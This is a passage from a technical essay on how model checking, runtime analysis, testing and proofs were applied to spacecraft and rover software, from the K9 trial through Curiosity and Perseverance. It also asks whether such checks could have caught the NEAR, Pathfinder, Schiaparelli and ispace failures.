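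The team replaced the abstraction with a clock that started at zero and, at each reading, either stayed the same or jumped forward by a random amount, up to a maximum. The new clock produced fewer impossible runs but also left out some possible ones, so it could hide errors. Brat and colleagues still thought the change was a good decision, since the team went on to find almost all the known errors. The team reported fewer false alarms with each version and spent less time on setup after the first. It ran the checker almost constantly through the second and third versions because the search was slow on such a large program.

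Two mistakes by the organizers also held the model checkers back. The checker relied on markings that showed where threads couldn't interrupt each other, but some were wrong, and fixing them took a fair part of the first session. The organizers had also supplied a program to generate every possible plan up to a given size, but it left some out, which hid one plan error until the last version.

The runtime analysis team reported one false alarm and the testers reported two, all because they misunderstood what the executive was supposed to do. The testers also spent little time working out the causes of the errors they reported, so the organizers had to judge which planted errors, if any, they had found. A failed test may show only that the output was wrong, without giving a counterexample to trace.

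The static analysis team had the hardest time with false alarms. PolySpace colors each operation in a program green if it is safe, red if it will certainly fail, gray if it can never run and orange if the tool can't decide or if only some runs fail. The participants had an overwhelming number of orange operations to check, and they reported many spurious errors and overlooked some obvious real ones. But while sorting through the warnings, they read the code closely enough to notice four unplanted errors that PolySpace wasn't designed to detect, such as wrong conditions in "if" statements. PolySpace was also slow. Long analyses usually took about eight hours, and at least one took 23.

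### How far to trust the result

Brat and colleagues say their results can't be generalized. Each method had only one team of two people, so nobody can separate the method's effect from the team's skill. Even if the method made no difference, the testers would have come last of the three teams about a third of the time. The concurrency result deserves more trust than the small sample suggests, because the researchers had predicted it and neither tool needs the scheduler to switch threads at the wrong moment to find a concurrency bug.

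The choice of planted errors should have helped the testers. The developers had already found and fixed all of them, probably by ordinary means, so they were likely to be among the easier errors for testing to catch. That makes the testers' poor result on deadlocks and races more surprising, although the developers had much longer to find the errors than the testers' 16 hours per version.

Other features of the trial favored the tools. The organizers included people who had built Java PathFinder and JPaX. They gave the model checkers a ready-made abstraction, the markings and the plan generator, and the time they spent preparing these didn't count toward the 48 hours. The translation also left out code that would have made the search harder. Setting up, running and interpreting the experiment took at least a person-year.

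The trial is therefore decent evidence that model checking and runtime analysis find deadlocks and races that ordinary test runs miss. Runtime analysis looks like the better place to start, because JPaX needed almost no preparation and gave no false alarms. The trial doesn't show that formal tools beat testing at finding plan errors, though the malformed plans suggest that testers would benefit from a program that generates plans systematically.

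### A model of the executive that made no mistakes

Akhavan, Bensalem and colleagues at Verimag, a laboratory in Grenoble, tried to check plan execution more thoroughly. In *Experiment on Verification of a Planetary Rover Controller*, they modeled both the executive and the plans as timed automata, the state machines with clocks that UPPAAL also uses.

They wrote a program that translates a plan into timed automata describing every acceptable way to carry it out, then inverts the result to describe every unacceptable way. Some timed automata can't be inverted, but these can because the same events at the same times always lead to the same state. The checker runs the inverted machine, called an observer, in step with the model of the executive. If the observer can reach an error state, the modeled executive can violate the plan.

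The team extracted the model of the executive by hand from about 8,000 lines of Java. They kept the threads that step through the plan, run actions and manage timers. They left out the database and the threads that watch it, assuming these worked. The method checks one plan at a time, so it can't show that the executive handles every plan correctly.

| Sample plan | Elements in the plan | States in the plan's automata | States in the executive's model |
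|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 127 | 323 |
| B | 3 | 196 | 771 |
| C | 6 | 164,391 | 3,269 |
| D | 6 | 1,617 | 4,172 |

The modeled executive correctly carried out every plan Akhavan and colleagues tried, in all of the model's possible runs. But they warn that a model extracted by hand may not match the code exactly. The model also needs the timing of the computer the code runs on, which isn't in the source code. They suggest running the real executive and checking its recorded behavior with the same observers, which covers fewer runs but requires no model of the software.

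### Generated plans and the real executive

After the trial, Artho, Barringer and colleagues from Ames and elsewhere took a similar approach with the full C++ executive (*Combining test case generation and runtime verification*, 2005). They used the model checker Java PathFinder to generate test plans, so it never had to search the executive itself. They wrote a short Java program that builds a plan by making arbitrary choices, and added the claim that the program can never finish building a valid plan. Every counterexample to this claim is a valid plan that can be used as a test.

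For each plan, the program also writes the temporal formulas that the run should satisfy, which removes the chore that had discouraged the runtime analysis team from using DBRover. In one sample plan, a drive takes 20 time units but must end between 10 and 16 units after it starts, so one formula requires the drive to fail. A script then runs the executive with a simulated rover and checks the record of events against the formulas. The formulas cover only part of a plan's meaning; for example, none requires a drive to start only once.

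An early version of the system, without generated plans, found a deadlock and a data race. With generated plans, the system found that the executive didn't enforce minimum durations for activities. If a drive had to last at least 10 time units and finished in 5, the executive counted it as a success.

The Verimag model did enforce lower limits. The Java code it was based on may have enforced them too, since that code was a translation of the C++ original and could have differed from it. But if the Java code had the same gap as the C++, the people who built the model by hand corrected the error without noticing it, and no search of the model could have found it.

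Artho and colleagues report that the executive's developer could run the test system without help and produced all the results himself. The missing lower limits went unfixed for a while after he found them, and the same error occurred again during a field test of the rover.

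## What happened when the methods moved to operational missions?

The clearest example of model checking on flight software is the Curiosity rover, where JPL engineers used it on a few critical modules and removed errors before launch. Model checking had much less influence on autonomy software. JPL relied almost entirely on testing to validate the planner that now schedules the Perseverance rover's days, and seems to have used formal tools on it only to look for common coding errors.

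### Deep Space 1's other software

The Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1 for only a few days. Ordinary flight software, written in C, ran the probe for the rest of the mission. In *Using SPIN Model Checking for Flight Software Verification*, Glück and Holzmann (2002) checked two modules of that software about three years after launch, so the modules flew without this check. They mainly wanted to see whether SPIN could reproduce a defect the engineers already knew about.

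In 1997, rewriting part of the executive for SPIN had taken 12 person-weeks. Glück and Holzmann avoided most of that work by letting SPIN call the original C functions. SPIN controlled which task ran next and which commands arrived, and everything else ran in the original C. That code depended on the probe's operating system and hardware, which a workstation doesn't have, so they wrote stand-in functions that could report either success or failure. The first module, which prepares data for transmission to Earth, had about 5,200 lines of C, and the file specifying how SPIN should run it had 146 lines.

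The known defect concerned a command to purge stored packets. A variable v is above zero while a purge is waiting, so the property was

□ (v > 0 → ◇ v = 0)

Within seconds, SPIN found two ways to violate the property. In the first, which was the known defect, the purge message is lost because the buffer is full, and the module waits forever for the purge. In the second, a steady stream of high-priority messages keeps the purge message from ever being processed. The second violation is less convincing because the artificial environment can send high-priority messages forever, while a real spacecraft presumably pauses.

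The second module runs up to eight command sequences at once. SPIN found a race condition in it that Glück and Holzmann hadn't been looking for.

1. A command arrives to deactivate sequence 3. The controller checks that the sequence is active, which it is, and passes the command to another task.
2. Before that task acts, a command arrives to activate sequence 3 again. The controller sees that the sequence is still active and rejects the command.
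3. The other task deactivates the sequence. It stays off, although the last command was to turn it on.

Human operators would be unlikely to send those two commands so close together, but onboard fault protection might if a second, more serious fault interrupted its response to the first. Glück and Holzmann couldn't tell whether the timing could occur in flight, and called the race a possible latent defect.

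They also had a tool that extracts SPIN models from C code automatically, but they found all three scenarios before they needed it. Without extraction, SPIN treats each call to a C function as a single step and can't switch tasks in the middle, so a check like this could miss a gap as narrow as the one in the Remote Agent's daemon.

### Spirit's eighteenth day

The rover Spirit landed on Mars on January 4, 2004, and stopped communicating normally on January 21, its eighteenth Martian day, or sol. The trouble began in its flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off and which the rover used to store files. Groce, Havelund and colleagues, in *Establishing Flight Software Reliability*, explain that the file system reserved working memory at startup according to how many files the flash held, including deleted ones. By Sol 18, files left over from the landing and 18 days of new data required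 more memory than the rover had. The failure then repeated itself:

1. The file system requests more memory than is available.
2. The flight software treats this as a severe error and resets the computer.
3. The software starts again, turns to the same file system and hits the same error.
4. It waits before the next reset, to give operators time to step in. The delays run 15 minutes, 15 minutes, one hour, and then the pattern repeats.

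Nobody on Earth could see the fault at first. Reeves and Neilson's *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly* reports that Spirit's signal dropped out 14 minutes early on the morning of Sol 18, and the team blamed bad weather at the ground station in Canberra. The rover still answered some commands to send a short "beep", but scheduled transmissions failed. Early on Sol 19, an orbiter picked up a signal from Spirit that contained only 2 minutes and 20 seconds of filler.

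Later that day the rover responded to a command sent at the very slow data rate reserved for serious faults. This puzzled the team, because a reset alone doesn't change the rate. They eventually worked out that each reset had erased the software's record of where the main antenna was pointing. When the next scheduled transmission called for that antenna, the software declared a radio fault and switched to the slow rate.

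Telemetry on Sol 20 finally showed the string of resets. More urgently, it showed that the rover had probably not shut down overnight and that its batteries were draining. The computer loaded alternate copies of the software at each reset, so a corrupted copy was an unlikely cause. The rover had also returned no recorded data, which suggested a problem with the flash memory.

Overnight before Sol 21, Spirit's batteries ran so low that a protection circuit disconnected them, and the rover came back on with the morning sun. That morning the team repeatedly sent a command that makes the software start without the flash file system. This time they regained control and could shut the rover down. The setting was lost whenever the power went off, so they would have to resend the command every morning until they repaired the file system. The Planetary Society's *Spirit is "In Recovery"* reports more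 than 125 reboots. The team saved what data it could and reformatted the flash, and Spirit returned to normal science on Sol 33.

Engineers disagree somewhat about what to call the cause. Reeves and Neilson blame a design error in the file-system software, made worse by two configuration errors. NASA's *MER Spirit Flash Memory Anomaly* (2004) attributes the anomaly to incorrect settings in two operating system modules. Groce and colleagues write that, strictly speaking, neither the file system nor the flight software had a bug, because both behaved as described, but that nobody had understood how they would interact.

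The last description matters most for verification because either part could have passed a check against its own description. Catching the problem required a property of the whole system, such as "the memory needed at startup never exceeds the memory available", and a test or model in which enough files could pile up. According to a CNN report that Leake quoted in an online forum, the longest ground trial of the file system lasted nine days, half as long as Spirit ran before it failed. A model checker might also have missed the problem, since engineers normally keep models small by allowing only a few files. To expose the failure in a small model, they would have had to shrink the rover's memory along with the number of files.

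### From proof to a million tests a night

Spirit's failure and some less publicized problems convinced JPL's engineers that commercial flash file systems were a poor choice for critical data. JPL's Laboratory for Reliable Software set out to build its own file system with a fixed allocation of memory.

Flash hardware makes this hard. A program can write to each page, a small unit of storage, only once before erasing it, and it can erase pages only in large blocks. The file system therefore has to keep track of outdated pages, spread the wear evenly and work around blocks that fail. It also has to handle a reset at any moment, so that an interrupted operation has either finished completely or left no visible trace.

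The team wanted to prove the design correct and then prove that the C code followed it. They spent about three months on the design with the ACL2 theorem prover and proved more than 230 theorems, but these showed only that the function for creating a directory gives the right result if it finishes. Proving that directories can never form a loop was especially difficult because the design had no clean layers for a proof to follow. The requirements and the hardware were also still changing. Groce and colleagues accept that such proofs are possible, citing an Australian group that proved an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines correct, but they didn't have time for one on a flight project's schedule.

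Automatic tools that prove properties of C code did even worse. The team tried them on a 50-line function that tidies up file names, reasoning that a tool that failed on something so small wouldn't be worth more time. Two tools that build abstract models found neither a proof nor an error. A third, which checks all runs up to a fixed length, confirmed the function for names of up to six characters but had not finished checking longer ones after 24 hours.

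Meanwhile, a test engineer had written a random tester as a stopgap. The hard part of random testing is knowing the right answer, so the engineer used a Linux file system as a reference. The tester applies the same random operation to the JPL system and the Linux one, then compares the return values, error codes and resulting files. If they differ, at least one system is wrong. The tester also occasionally injects a hardware failure or reset into the JPL system alone and checks that the interrupted operation either finished or had no effect.

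Most purely random operations, such as deleting files that don't exist, would be useless, so the tester usually builds on file names that have already worked. If it has created /a and /b, it might try /a/c next, but not /c/a, which no correct file system would accept. It also keeps the names of deleted files, because file systems often fail by letting deleted files reappear. The team also ran the tests on unrealistically small storage devices, so that rare conditions such as a full device came up constantly.

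This worked much better than the team expected. It exposed dozens of subtle errors, including some that needed a write to fail in the middle of renaming a file. The tester could run a million tests overnight. If an error appears in one test in a million, the chance of finding it in one night is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

and in three nights about 95 percent. Independence is a fair assumption here, because the program draws each test at random, unlike the Remote Agent's repeated ground runs. But if the error appears in one test in a billion, reaching 95 percent takes about 3,000 nights, or more than eight years.

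The team later made SPIN its main testing tool. SPIN chooses the operations, runs the actual C code, and backs up whenever it reaches a state it has already visited. The tests still compare the code with a reference system, but they avoid much of the repetition in random testing and tend to produce shorter failing sequences, which are easier to debug. There are still far too many states to search completely, so Groce and colleagues call this testing, even though a model checker does it.

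The team tried these methods on nine storage modules, some of them meant for Curiosity:

| Method | Modules tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | 5 | partial success on designs, failure on code |
| Static analysis | 7 | success on all |
| Random testing | 8 | success on all |
| Tools that build abstract models | 4 | failure on all |
| Checking all runs up to a fixed length | 4 | failure on 3, very limited result on 1 |
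| SPIN running the real code | 7 | success on 6, very limited result on 1 |

"Success" means that the method found errors or proved properties, which is much easier for a tester than for a theorem prover. The team also put more effort into some methods than others. Even so, the automated tests found hundreds of errors in code that had to be reliable, which is a strong practical argument for the choice. The tests could not show that no errors remained.

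### Curiosity

Curiosity landed in August 2012 with 120 tasks running in parallel, so race conditions could occur in many parts of its software. JPL's engineers used SPIN, together with a tool that extracts models from C code, on several critical components, including the algorithm that decides which of the rover's two computers takes control at startup, the flash file system, and the software that manages stored data.

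The engineers reported several vulnerabilities, which they removed before launch. They didn't describe the vulnerabilities or say how many there were, and NASA's rules kept them from publishing the flight code. This is the clearest case of model checking improving software that a mission depended on, but outsiders can't judge how serious the errors were.

To show how the procedure worked, the engineers instead used a public algorithm that lets several tasks add and remove items at both ends of a queue. Its inventors had published it with a proof. Someone who later tried to formalize the proof with a theorem prover found, after several months, that both the proof and the algorithm were wrong. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport then showed that a model checker could find the flaw in less than two days, most of it spent writing the model by hand. JPL's tools extracted the model automatically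 and produced a counterexample in about 12 seconds, of which the search took 0.02 seconds. The engineers already knew the algorithm had an error, but the example shows how much less work modeling took than in 1997, at least for small pieces of C.

Most of the analysis of Curiosity's code was more routine. Four static analyzers checked all of the code every night. In 145 code reviews between 2008 and 2012, the programmers went through about 30,000 reports from the tools and 10,000 comments from colleagues, and changed the code in response to about 84 percent of them. They also left assertions enabled in flight, whereas earlier missions had disabled them after testing. A failed assertion normally puts the spacecraft into a safe state, so the assertions serve as a simple form of runtime monitoring.

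At least one later problem occurred close to the checked code. In February 2013, around Sol 200, an error appeared in the flash memory of one of Curiosity's two computers. Engineers could diagnose the failure only because the second computer could report on the first. They recovered the faulty computer by isolating the bad memory and giving it a file system half the original size. The failure began in the hardware, so it isn't evidence of a mistake that SPIN should have caught. But the engineers also added a timer that limits how long the software can keep running, which suggests that their existing fault protection hadn't dealt with the failure well enough.

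### Satellite designs and a language for plans

European researchers have concentrated on designs, which engineers can check before anyone writes flight code. In *Formal correctness, safety, dependability, and performance analysis of a satellite*, Esteve and colleagues (2012) modeled the whole design of a satellite platform while its manufacturer developed it by conventional means. Their model covered normal behavior and failures, and its discrete part had nearly 50 million states.

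The work revealed numerous inconsistencies in the early design documents. Building a formal model forces people to notice where documents contradict each other, so some of these inconsistencies may well have come to light before any tool ran. The tools also generated fault trees, diagrams that trace how component failures combine to cause a system failure, which engineers usually draw by hand. The model was so large that it strained the algorithms. Since it covered the design and not the code, it provides little evidence about programming errors in whatever software eventually flew.

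Chrszon, Maurer and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) later studied how large such models can get before the tools become too slow. In *Model Checking of Spacecraft Operational Designs* (2025), they modeled how a satellite switches between modes and used several model checkers to search for deadlocks and livelocks (where a system stays busy without making progress). They could vary the number of components and how they communicated. Speed mattered because they wanted engineers with no training in formal methods to be able to run the checks during design sessions, which last about four hours.

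This can catch deadlocks, for example. Suppose a satellite may be idle only if its instrument is off, and may operate only if the instrument is on. To go from operating to idle, it can't switch the instrument off first, because it would be operating with the instrument off, and it can't go idle first, because it would be idle with the instrument on. Each change has to wait for the other. Chrszon and colleagues avoid this deadlock in their example by making both changes in one step.

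Chrszon and colleagues' method removes every state that breaks such a rule, assuming the finished satellite will prevent those states. The checker can therefore find rules that leave the satellite stuck, but it can't find software that breaks the rules. They call the results promising for early design. They checked a representative model built for the study, not flight software.

Gilles Dowek, César Muñoz and Corina Păsăreanu wrote a formal semantics for NASA's plan language PLEXIL. A formal semantics defines mathematically what every plan means. This removes the kind of doubt that arose in the K9 trial, where testers raised false alarms because they misunderstood what the executive was supposed to do with a plan. A PLEXIL plan is a tree of nodes, and many nodes can change state in the same step. The researchers defined the rules for these steps and used a theorem prover to show that execution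 is deterministic, so the same plan always runs the same way if the outside events are the same.

Dowek, Muñoz and Camilo Rocha then turned the rules into a form a computer could run, which exposed two problems in the design of the original rules. Both results concern the PLEXIL language itself, so an executive can still contain errors in how it applies the rules. Engineers can now look for such errors by running a plan on both the executive and the runnable rules and comparing the results. NASA had used PLEXIL in demonstrations, including some with prototype rovers and a Mars drill.

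### Perseverance's planner

Perseverance landed in February 2021 and at first followed fixed schedules from Earth. Since October 5, 2023, an onboard planner has scheduled most of its activities, including when it sleeps and when it heats its motors. (This planner is a conventional search program. It has nothing to do with the language model that, as R&D World reports, helped plan two of the rover's drives in December 2025.)

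The planner avoids the backtracking that made the Remote Agent's planner run out of time. It takes activities in order of priority, puts each one in a slot that satisfies the constraints, and never revisits that choice. *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) describes an argument that the planner always finishes, because every part of the algorithm does a bounded amount of work. The paper also gives a formula for the running time. If the number of heating periods stays the same, doubling the number of activities makes the work at most about eight times larger. The engineers estimated that a run would take less than 30 seconds, where the Remote Agent had needed 50 to 90 minutes. The drawback is that the planner may leave out an activity that a more thorough search would have fitted in.

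A second task, the plan controller, starts activities earlier or later than planned as conditions change. If an activity runs too long or fails, the planner makes a new schedule. This happens about 16 times a day, so testers could not cover every combination of events.

*In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) explains how the team chose its tests. The team divided 154 requirements among 32 groups of tests and ran most of the tests in a simulator about six times faster than real time. In one test, activity C could start only if activity A had succeeded and B had finished. The tester made A fail. C dropped out of the schedule, as it should, but two later activities, D and E, could still run because D needed C only to be finished or absent from the schedule, and E needed the same of D. The team also converted real plans from earlier in the mission and ran them with the planner in control,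 which a team preparing software for a landing could not have done. These runs led the team to drop a planned campaign of formal Monte Carlo testing, which runs a system under many randomly varied conditions.

Parjan and Gaines counted 57 anomalies in the tests. Several of the critical ones involved heating, where the planner must handle complicated temperature tables and heaters that keep running while the main computer sleeps. Some led to software changes and others only to new rules for operators. Reich and Chien later counted 59 problem reports from testing and 6 anomalies in flight. In mid-2023, before regular use began, the team also ran three short trials of the planner on Mars.

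*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that the rover's planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 sols by September 25, 2025, and that no anomaly had forced the team back to fixed schedules. This is far more experience than the Remote Agent had, but the planner's job is also simpler, because operators decide what the rover should do and limit when it can do it.

Accounts differ slightly on which formal methods the mission used. Parjan and Gaines write that its flight software developers, including some who worked on the planner, used model checking and static analysis, but they don't name any part of the planner that was model checked. Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, lists only static analyzers for the planner. Reich and Chien also mention tools that check for memory errors during tests. Any model checking was most likely done on other rover software.

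Nobody appears to have used a model checker to look for races between the planner and the plan controller, or for bad plans that the constraints allow. The first omission is a little surprising, because the protocol between the two tasks looks small enough for SPIN to check. They pass activities to each other under a fixed rule that the planner may not schedule anything new to start in the next few moments, because the start time might pass before the planner finishes.

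Perseverance is typical in this respect. Chien surveyed autonomy software that had flown, including the planner that ran the Earth Observing 1 satellite for over a dozen years and the software that picks targets for rover instruments. The formal methods used on this software were mostly limited to static analyzers. The survey doesn't mention the SPIN search of Earth Observing 1's planning model, so the search presumably remained a research exercise.

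Chien still expects formal methods to become essential as autonomy grows more complex, but gives four reasons why engineers rarely use them now. Writing formal specifications takes a lot of work and can introduce mistakes. Space problems mix time, geometry, and quantities such as energy, which the tools handle badly. Complete searches are often too large to run. Expertise is also scarce, and Chien's example is Curiosity, where the people who checked the code for race conditions were among the world's leading experts in the field.

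## Which flight failures lay outside anything that had been modelled?

As far as the public record shows, most of the well-known failures of onboard decision logic occurred in software that nobody had formally checked, so they don't count as misses by formal verification. To catch one of these failures, a check would have needed both a property that the failure violated and a model of the software's surroundings in which the failure could happen.

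No failure described below occurred in software that had passed a formal check of the relevant property. The closest case is Curiosity's 2013 memory fault, which began in hardware. This record is good, but it rests on few cases because so little flight software had been formally checked. Engineers had checked parts of the Remote Agent, but its problems in flight, including the deadlock, arose in parts they had not checked. For NEAR, Mars Pathfinder, Spirit, Schiaparelli and ispace's first lunar lander, there is no public record of any formal check before the failure.

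### A lost message and a different file

Small programs called monitors turned raw sensor values into simple facts, such as the state of the ion engine, and sent these to the Remote Agent. During the Remote Agent's second run, on May 21, 1999, one of these messages was lost between the flight software and the RAX manager as the engine was starting up. The Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state no longer matched the real engine, and the executive stopped sending start-up commands. Nayak and colleagues, who were still looking for the cause of the loss on May 28, considered stopping the correct response to a missing confirmation. Bernard and colleagues reported in February 2000 that nobody had found the cause.

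The property that failed is easy to write:

□ (engine changes state → ◇ estimate matches engine)

Whether a model checker would have found the violation depends on the model of the message channel. The property can hold if every message arrives, but if the channel can drop a message, the checker soon finds a run in which the engine changes state, the message is lost and no later message corrects the estimate.

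The engineers could have written all this down. According to Bernard and colleagues, the team already knew that the Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages. Resending the values at regular intervals would have solved the problem, but the team considered this out of scope for an experiment. They would have learned little from a counterexample, though it might have made the risk harder to dismiss.

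The surprise in the first run did less harm. The planner backtracked more than it had on the ground because the file of candidate asteroids was different. The team saw the extra backtracking on a graph of search depth against steps taken. They had believed conditions on the spacecraft and the papabed were practically identical.

The relevant property is that the planner finds a plan within its time limit for every file the navigation software might supply. Engineers could have specified this in advance, but no available tool could have checked it, because the domain model doesn't include the planner's search time. Comparing the two files would have revealed the difference within seconds. Bernard and colleagues took the planner's success as evidence of robustness, which is reasonable for that file, but it is little evidence that the planner would succeed on the next one.

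### NEAR's aborted burn

On December 20, 1998, the Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous probe (NEAR) started its main engine to match speeds with the asteroid Eros, but the onboard software shut the engine down within a fraction of a second. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (NEAR Anomaly Review Board, 1999) traces the shutdown to an acceleration limit that was set too low. The software averaged four accelerometer readings taken a hundredth of a second apart and aborted the burn if the sideways acceleration exceeded 0.10 m/s². The jolt of a normal engine start probably exceeded 0.15 m/s².

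The engine had fired once before, in July 1997, and the accelerometers had recorded a similar jolt. Nobody realized that the jolt was significant, or that it could matter more as the spacecraft used up propellant and became lighter.

The property here is that a normal engine start never triggers an abort:

□ (normal start → ¬ abort)

Proving that a normal start would not trigger the abort only requires comparing the largest normal jolt with the threshold. But the proof depends on the value assumed for the jolt. If an engineer had assumed that a normal start produced at most 0.08 m/s², the proof would have been valid and the abort would still have happened. The 1997 measurement could have supplied a realistic value, but an engineer who thought to use it would hardly have needed a model checker to find the problem.

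The abort alone need not have done much harm, since the team had already loaded a backup burn for the next day. The greater damage came from the script of commands that ran after the abort. NEAR could turn by firing thrusters or by changing the speed of heavy reaction wheels inside the spacecraft. It used thrusters during a burn, and the abort script should have switched it back to the wheels, but the command to do so was missing.

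1. The software fires the thrusters to begin a 19-degree turn toward the Sun, which leaves the spacecraft rotating at about 1 degree per second.
2. The script cuts power to the thrusters 24 seconds after the engine shuts down. The wheels take over by default but can't stop the rotation in time, so the spacecraft swings past the Sun.
3. About 38 minutes after the shutdown, the software turns the thrusters back on to get rid of the excess momentum.
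4. When this ends, the thrusters still have power for a few seconds. The software is still in thruster mode, so it fires them to point at the Sun again and puts momentum back in.

NEAR was silent for 27 hours and used 29 kg of fuel. It reached Eros 13 months late. The review board thought the team could probably have recovered in time for a backup burn if the script had been correct.

This error would have suited a model checker much better than the threshold. The property is that after any abort, the wheels end up in control:

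□ (abort → ◇ wheel mode)

The model needs only a few variables, such as whether the thrusters have power and which mode the software is in, plus an environment in which an abort can happen at any moment. It can leave out the cause of the abort, so the engineers could have found the missing command without knowing about the jolt. They certainly could have written the property, because the 1997 version of the script contained the command. The board never learned when or why the command disappeared, though the operators had since moved to a new scripting tool and copied some old scripts into it by hand.

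Ordinary simulation would also have found the error. The team had rehearsed the burn on a simulator but had not rehearsed an abort. When investigators later simulated aborts, the problem appeared every time.

The board could explain only about the first 47 minutes. It ran 128 simulations, and its inspectors found 17 errors in the software and its parameters, but neither explained the hours of wasted thruster firings that followed. Several timers had the same 300-second limit, which the board warned could cause race conditions. A timed model of the kind UPPAAL checks might have helped with those. The cause of the rest of the failure is unknown, so nobody can say which property would have exposed it.

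### Mars Pathfinder's twelve states

After landing on July 4, 1997, Mars Pathfinder began losing contact with Earth at unpredictable moments when its computer reset itself. The cause was priority inversion, in which an urgent task has to wait for a less urgent one. *The Spin Model Checker* (Holzmann, 2003) reduces the problem to a very small model.

The model has two tasks that share a lock, which only one of them can hold at a time. The less urgent task may run only while the urgent one is idle. Suppose the less urgent task takes the lock, and then the urgent task wakes up and tries to take it. The urgent task can't continue without the lock, and the less urgent task can't run to release it because the urgent one is no longer idle.

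Each of the two tasks can be in one of four positions: idle, waiting for the lock, just past taking it, and running. That makes 16 combinations, and the lock rules out the four in which both tasks hold it. Two of the remaining 12 states are deadlocks. SPIN's default check can reach one of these deadlocks in three steps.

The model is a little too strict. An ordinary scheduler lets a less urgent task run while the urgent one is blocked, so two tasks alone would cause only a short wait. In the usual form of priority inversion, a third task of middling priority keeps the holder of the lock from running. This causes a long delay instead of a permanent deadlock, and the property needs a deadline d:

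□ (urgent task requests lock → ◇[0, d] urgent task has lock)

Engineers could have written this before launch, since priority inversion was already a well-documented hazard. Priority inversion concerns the order in which tasks run, as did the errors that SPIN found in the Remote Agent's executive that same spring. Of the unchecked failures discussed here, this is the one model checking was most likely to prevent.

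But Holzmann built the model years later, when everyone knew which two tasks and which lock to include. He warns that a naive model of the same problem could overwhelm even the most powerful model checker, and that a simple model is often harder to find than a complex one.

### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander crashed on Mars on October 19, 2016, after its software calculated that it was below the ground. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public report of the agency's inquiry, gives the sequence:

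1. The parachute opens at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander swings more violently than expected. Its rotation rate goes above the range that its gyroscopes can measure, and they raise a saturation flag.
2. While the flag is up, the software assumes that the lander is rotating steadily at the top of the range. In fact it is swinging back and forth. The estimate of its orientation ends up wrong by about 165 degrees, which is nearly upside down.
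3. The radar correctly measures the distance to the ground. The software converts this distance r into an altitude using the estimated tilt θ.
4. The result disagrees with the altitude from the other sensors for more than five seconds. The software uses the radar anyway, because the lander can't land without it, and doesn't question the estimated orientation.
5. The calculated altitude is low enough for the software to release the parachute. It fires the landing thrusters for three seconds and shuts them off.
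6. The lander falls from about 3.7 km and hits the ground at roughly 150 m/s.

The conversion in step 3 is

altitude = r cos θ

The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 km becomes an altitude of about −3.6 km. The software shut off the thrusters when the lander's energy, the sum of a height term and a speed term, fell below a limit. At −3.6 km, with Martian gravity of 3.7 m/s², that sum is negative at any speed up to about 160 m/s.

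The engineers had expected the saturation flag to last 15 milliseconds. At an illustrative rate of 150 degrees per second, an error of about 2 degrees builds up in 15 milliseconds, while an error of 165 degrees takes more than a second. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds.

One property that could have exposed the problem is that the estimated orientation always stays close to the true one. A violation would have appeared only in a model whose gyroscope could stay saturated for about a second. The engineers' simulator left out the parachute's pulsing, which the inquiry thought was enough to explain the swing, so nobody treated saturation as a danger. Nobody had measured how long the saturation flag lasted, either. Without that measurement, the engineers could have written the property but not the right model.

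The other property is that the estimated altitude is never negative during the descent. This property is easy to write, and the inquiry recommends it as a check for future landers. But a model checker using the engineers' figure of 15 milliseconds would probably have confirmed it, because an error of 2 degrees is too small to make the estimated altitude negative.

Runtime monitoring would have been more useful here, since a check that runs during the descent doesn't depend on a model of the parachute. But a check only helps if the software responds well to the result. In this case the software detected that its sensors disagreed, then combined the inconsistent values as programmed. The inquiry therefore also recommends backup landing modes, such as one that uses the radar to estimate orientation.

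The algorithm model for the guidance software gave the rotation rate the wrong sign during saturation, and a subcontractor reproduced the mistake in the code. The mistake made no difference to the crash, but a proof that the code matched the model would not have caught it, because it was in both.

### A good reading rejected

ispace, a Japanese company, lost its first lunar lander in April 2023 because of the opposite problem. Schiaparelli's software accepted an impossible altitude, while ispace's software rejected a correct one. The lander crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground drops steeply, and its measured altitude suddenly rose. The software treated the jump as a sensor fault and ignored further readings. It was left with an estimate that was far too low.

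The filter was a sensible precaution, and it would have passed a check against faulty sensors over flat ground. The missing property is that the software doesn't permanently reject a working sensor:

□ (altimeter works → ◇ software uses altimeter)

The model of the surroundings would have needed to cover the terrain along the approach, including the crater rim. Orbital maps of the Moon show such rims, so the engineers could have modelled this one.

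Writing the property would not have shown how to satisfy it. At the moment of the jump, a faulty altimeter over flat ground and a working altimeter over a cliff can give the same readings. These two cases form a critical pair of the kind Cimatti and colleagues search for. To tell them apart, a filter needs a map, a second sensor, or enough time to check whether later readings are consistent with each other.

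### What kind of error each one was

The table sorts the cases by the kind of error. Schiaparelli and NEAR appear twice because each failure needed two separate mistakes.

| Kind of error | Case | Property | What the model had to include | Could engineers have written it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code error | NEAR's abort script | after an abort, the wheels take control | an abort at any moment | yes, the 1997 script satisfied it |
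| Code error | Mars Pathfinder | an urgent task gets the lock in time | competing tasks and a scheduler | yes, the hazard was well known |
| Wrong parameter | NEAR's threshold | a normal start never causes an abort | the true size of the jolt | yes, from the 1997 data |
| Missing requirement | Remote Agent's lost message | the estimate comes to match the engine | a channel that drops messages | yes, the team knew of the weakness |
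| Missing requirement | Schiaparelli's altitude | the altitude is never negative | a long saturation | yes, though their model would have hidden the violation |
| Wrong assumption about the world | Schiaparelli's orientation | the estimate stays close to the truth | a violent swing and a long saturation | the property yes, the model only after more tests |
| Wrong assumption about the world | ispace's lander | a working altimeter stays in use | steep terrain | yes, from maps |
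| Wrong assumption about the world | Remote Agent's asteroid file | a plan arrives in time for any file | all likely files and the planner's search | the property yes, a practical check no |

The boundaries are debatable. For example, the 15 milliseconds could count as a wrong parameter, and a missing command in a script is only loosely a code error.

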